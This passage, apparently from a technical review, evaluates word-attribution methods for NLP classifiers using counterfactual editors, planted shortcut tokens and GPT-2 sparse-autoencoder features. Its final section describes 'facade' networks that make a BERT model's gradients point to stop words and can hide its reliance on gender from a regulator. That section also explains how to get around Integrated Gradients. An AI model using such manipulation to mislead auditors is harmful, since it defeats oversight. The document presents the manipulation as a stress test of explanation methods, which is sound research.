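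For the fine-tuned model, hardly any text counted as unnatural, even with masks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to style. But training the model only to output labels may have made its likelihoods a poor guide to what is natural, so the result doesn't show that the model classifies masked texts sensibly.

For the fine-tuned model, the attribution methods also ranked in much the same order whether the editor rewrote the tokens or the program masked them, deleted them or blocked attention to them. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed closely. Fluent edits therefore seem to matter most for models that have not been trained on the task.

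### What the editor contributes

A good editor may be able to flip the label by changing almost any words, in which case the test is weak evidence about the attribution. In "the film is good", the word "is" plays no role in the toy classifier, and removing it leaves the score at 2. But an editor that may change only "is" can replace it with "not", which lowers the score to −2. An attribution that ranked "is" first would then get the best possible result on this test.

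Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built an editor to flip labels with small changes to the text. They mask the tokens with the largest gradient norms, have a language model fill the gaps to fit the opposite label, and search for the smallest share of masked tokens that flips the label. The search samples 15 rewrites at each of four masking levels and runs for up to three rounds, each starting from the best rewrites so far.

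With a RoBERTa classifier, this flipped the label of all 5,000 IMDb reviews tested and changed 17.3 per cent of the words on average. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor on randomly masked text instead, it still flipped every label, but the edits changed 25.7 per cent of the words. Even an editor with no special training flipped 99.5 per cent of the labels. The flip rate here therefore can't show whether the words to edit were chosen well, though the size of the edit still might.

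The comparison is also weaker evidence for gradients than it appears, because Ross and colleagues describe the random masking as a change to the editor's training, not to how words are chosen in the final search. The smaller edits may therefore show that gradients help train an editor, without showing that they find the right places to edit.

The classifier apparently relied on a review's numerical rating when there was one. One review praises a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ends with the rating 7/10. Changing the rating to 4/10 was enough to make the label negative. Ross and colleagues examined 902 of the smallest edits. When the target was "negative", the edits unusually often removed tokens such as "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" and inserted tokens such as "awful", "1" and "4". A person reversing the sentiment of the 7/10 review would have changed the praise. On 76 reviews for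 which a human rewrite also flipped the label, the program changed only 30 per cent of the tokens that people had changed.

In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) compared gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP as ways to choose words to guide an edit. They computed the attributions on a BERT classifier, then gave a large language model the top words and some example rewrites, and asked it to rewrite the text with a different label. On SST-2, the flip rates were between 89 and 100 per cent across all four methods and three language models.

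The guides made little difference in most cases. With the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, leaving out the important words when creating the examples lowered the SST-2 flip rate by at most 2.5 points. On news topics, the rate fell from 77 to 41.5 per cent with gradients as the guide, but by less than 5 points with each of the other three guides.

These flip rates are even weaker evidence about BERT, because the language model that wrote each text also judged whether its label had changed. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the attributions, measured mostly with deletion tests, and the quality of the rewrites. But each correlation compares only four methods, and the paper checks several combinations of measures. Four items in random order match a given ranking perfectly once in 24 tries on average, so a strong correlation could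 arise by chance. The paper also names LIME and Integrated Gradients as the best guides in one place and LIME and SHAP in another.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that flips depend on the editor. They asked ten language models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to label a text and then edit it so that their own label would change. The flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Because the same model did both tasks, part of the increase could come from changes in the predictor. Asking the models to name the key evidence first made their edits smaller and closer to what people had marked, but less consistent at flipping the label.

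The best defence of the editor-based test is its random baseline. On SST-2, the smallest editor flipped the fine-tuned model's label for 67.5 per cent of sentences by rewriting the most salient tokens, but for only 22.5 per cent by rewriting random ones, so its success clearly depended on which tokens it rewrote. The defence is weaker for the instruction-tuned model on IMDb, where the smallest editor flipped 37.5 per cent of labels from salient tokens and 30 per cent from random ones. A 6-billion-parameter editor flipped more labels from random tokens (55.5 per cent) than from salient ones (44 per cent). Saliency still had a slightly better average masking score (44.0 against 45.8, where lower is better), so which ranking was better depends on the measure.

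### Planting the important words

Ratings like "7/10" are shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial ones, so that they knew which tokens an attribution should find. They copied some of the training texts, inserted new tokens at random positions and set the label according to the tokens. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

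- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the last two, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that a model could not use the token alone as a cue.

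They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained with the shortcuts were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The models trained with the shortcuts must have used the planted tokens, since nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

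The next table shows precision on SST-2, measured as the percentage of top-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The gradient methods here use the class score, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies with words replaced by the unknown token.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
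|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L2 norm) | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient times embedding | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown or mask token | 100 | 87 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

The baseline in the fourth row is the unknown token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.

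Saliency was nearly perfect on BERT, while gradient times embedding was much better on the LSTM. For the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, saliency had a precision of about 50 per cent, usually because it found one planted token and missed the other. Both tokens appeared only by the 11th place in the ranking on average for the token in context, and by the 15th for the ordered pair, so a developer looking at the top few words would have seen only half of the rule.

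A planted token may matter little if the review already supports the same label, since removing the token would then leave the prediction unchanged. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

The main weakness is that a new token with a single purpose is much easier to find than a word like "horror", which also has an ordinary meaning. All the results also come from one training run per model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as a more natural cue. They found attention heads that steer the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review, and developed a method to trace those early decisions back to the tokens.

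### Why saliency and gradient times embedding change places

Gradient times embedding beat saliency by a wide margin in the deletion tests on LSTMs, but saliency did better in the editor-based test on the fine-tuned Gemma model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test why, and the two experiments differ in several ways.

The type of network is the best-supported explanation. Bastings and colleagues found the same reversal between an LSTM and BERT in a single test that used the same data and planted tokens for both. The order also reversed between an LSTM and RoBERTa in Madsen, Meade and colleagues' retraining test. But these networks differ in size, pretraining and architecture, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Architecture also can't fully explain the reversal, because for the instruction-tuned Gemma model on IMDb, gradient times embedding was slightly ahead of saliency with all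 three editors, for example by 41.2 to 42.1 with the smallest editor.

The sign of the product probably explains part of the gap on BERT. With the single-token shortcut on SST-2, gradient times embedding ranked the planted token first in 29 per cent of the sentences, but the token's average rank was 17. Its average rank in the other sentences must have been about 24, which is close to the bottom of the list, since the sentences have about 20 words and BERT splits some of them into several tokens. The IMDb figures follow the same pattern. The product was therefore often large but negative, as if the token counted against the label it had determined.

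Ranking by absolute value would have found many of these tokens. This fits Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's results on RoBERTa, where the absolute product did better than the signed one. But erasure scores are also signed, and on the fine-tuned Gemma model erasure did almost as well as saliency, so a sign is not a disadvantage in itself.

The zero baseline is another likely cause, since gradient times embedding depends on it and saliency does not. On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times embedding in all nine tests, to two decimal places. One would expect this if the line to zero runs through the vectors that BERT normalises. Differentiating the earlier identity F(cz) = F(z), with z now standing for all the tokens' vectors, gives

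∇F(cz) = ∇F(z) / c

Every token's gradient is divided by the same number, so each point on the line ranks the tokens in the same order, and averaging over 100 or 1,000 points does not change the ranking. With mask tokens as the baseline, precision on the single-token shortcut rose from 29 to 71 per cent. With padding tokens, it was 79 per cent on the single-token shortcut but only 14 per cent on the ordered pair.

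Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also used contrastive scores. This can't have favoured saliency over gradient times embedding, because both use the gradient of the same score difference. But it may have harmed Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, because for these methods they scaled each label's attribution vector to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose two words contribute 6 and 2 to the predicted label's score, and 3 and 1 to the other label's. The true differences are 3 and 1, but after scaling the two vectors are identical, so both differences are zero. They also ran Integrated Gradients with only five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20. Its last place on the fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence against the method.

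The limit of 50 per cent masking affects the size of the gaps, because texts that never flip all count as 50, however much more masking they would have needed. For the texts that did flip, the average worked out from the table is about 26 per cent of tokens for saliency and 20 per cent for gradient times embedding. The average for gradient times embedding is probably lower because it flipped fewer texts and those were the easiest. The limit did not create saliency's lead, since saliency had flipped more than twice as many labels by the time the limit applied.

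The two tests may also reward different things. Deleting a word measures its contribution, which gradient times embedding is meant to estimate. An editor can replace a word with almost anything, so the editing test may favour positions where a change would have a large effect, which is closer to what saliency measures. This can be only a small part of the explanation, though, because masking or deleting tokens on the fine-tuned Gemma model ranked the methods in much the same order as rewriting them, and Bastings and colleagues did not edit the texts after computing the attributions.

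### Adding or deleting one piece of sentiment

Changing one thing in an ordinary sentence, with an obvious effect on its sentiment, is a smaller intervention than planting a shortcut. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with SST-2 sentences in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. Their attributions are for features inside GPT-2 Small, not for words. The 32,768 features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.

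Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers to predict sentiment from the features, one linear and one a small neural network, and averaged the attributions for each over 2,000 sentences. Then they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between the attributions and these changes for 116 features. For importance, the correlation uses only their sizes, and for direction it also uses their signs.

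| Classifier and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP or Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, the classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

None of the direction correlations for SHAP, Integrated Gradients or gradient times input differs significantly from zero. On the neural network, these three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement did not show that they had found what changes GPT-2's output.

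This mismatch is weaker evidence against the attributions than it looks, because they explain the added classifiers, while the experiment measures GPT-2's choice of next word. The attributions are exact for the linear classifier, so the mismatch there must have another source.

The averaging also makes the direction almost meaningless. For the linear classifier, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean activation in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The classifier's weights avoid this problem, which may be why they predict direction much better. SHAP values for single sentences also did a little better than the averages. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time, the direction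 correlations were 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause with a clear sentiment to some neutral ones. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletions and 70 per cent of the additions. They then measured how often a changed feature got a higher attribution than an unchanged one (0.5 would be chance). For SHAP, the figure was 0.79 after additions but only 0.52 after deletions.

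Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which stands out. A simpler reason may also be that the features that represented the deleted word are mostly inactive in the shortened sentence, so attributions computed on that sentence reveal little about them. Attributions for words have the same limitation.

### Models built to have misleading gradients

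Planted cues change what a model relies on. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) instead changed a model's gradients while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to give every label about the same probability but have large gradients on chosen words, such as stop words. They then added its outputs to those of a BERT classifier.

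A function can have large gradients even if its output hardly varies. The function 0.001 × sin(10,000x) stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a classifier's score would almost never change a label, yet it could easily dominate the gradient.

On SST-2, the combined model gave the same label as the original for 99 per cent of sentences, and its accuracy was 92.2 per cent, compared with 92.7 for the original. The next table shows how often the top-ranked token was a stop word. "Gradient" is the absolute value of gradient times embedding, computed from the loss. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. For the last column, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

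| Method | Original model (%) | With facade (%) | With facade and small original gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 13.9 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.5 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 |

The first version failed completely against Integrated Gradients. The facade's output is nearly the same at both ends of the line, so by completeness its share of the attributions must add up to almost nothing. Its steep slopes up and down largely cancel along the way. The protection is incomplete because large attributions for individual words can still cancel in the total. The last column shows that a more determined developer can get around it.

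The facade also distorted the results of methods that use gradients to choose words. After input reduction, 61.5 per cent of the remaining tokens were stop words, up from 21.7 per cent. In a classifier that used gender to tell surgeons from physicians, the same facade, trained only on sentiment, cut the average attribution of gendered pronouns from 0.017 (15 per cent above the average for all tokens) to 0.006 (56 per cent below). A regulator who looked only at gradients might have concluded that the model ignored gender.

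The altered model's gradients still correctly measure its sensitivity. The facade works because real texts are isolated points in the space of word vectors, and a model's outputs at those points barely constrain its gradients. This is also true of unaltered models, so high accuracy is no reason to trust a model's gradients.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues describe the experiment as a worst-case stress test. It does not show that ordinary training produces such slopes, so how well gradients work on a normal model still has to be measured. The researchers recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. In this experiment, the gradient and SmoothGrad agreed on the wrong words. The trick does not affect methods such as LIME, which only run the model on altered texts, but other researchers have found ways to fool those. A simple check is to remove the stop words and run the classifier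 again. If the score barely changes, the attribution overstated their importance.
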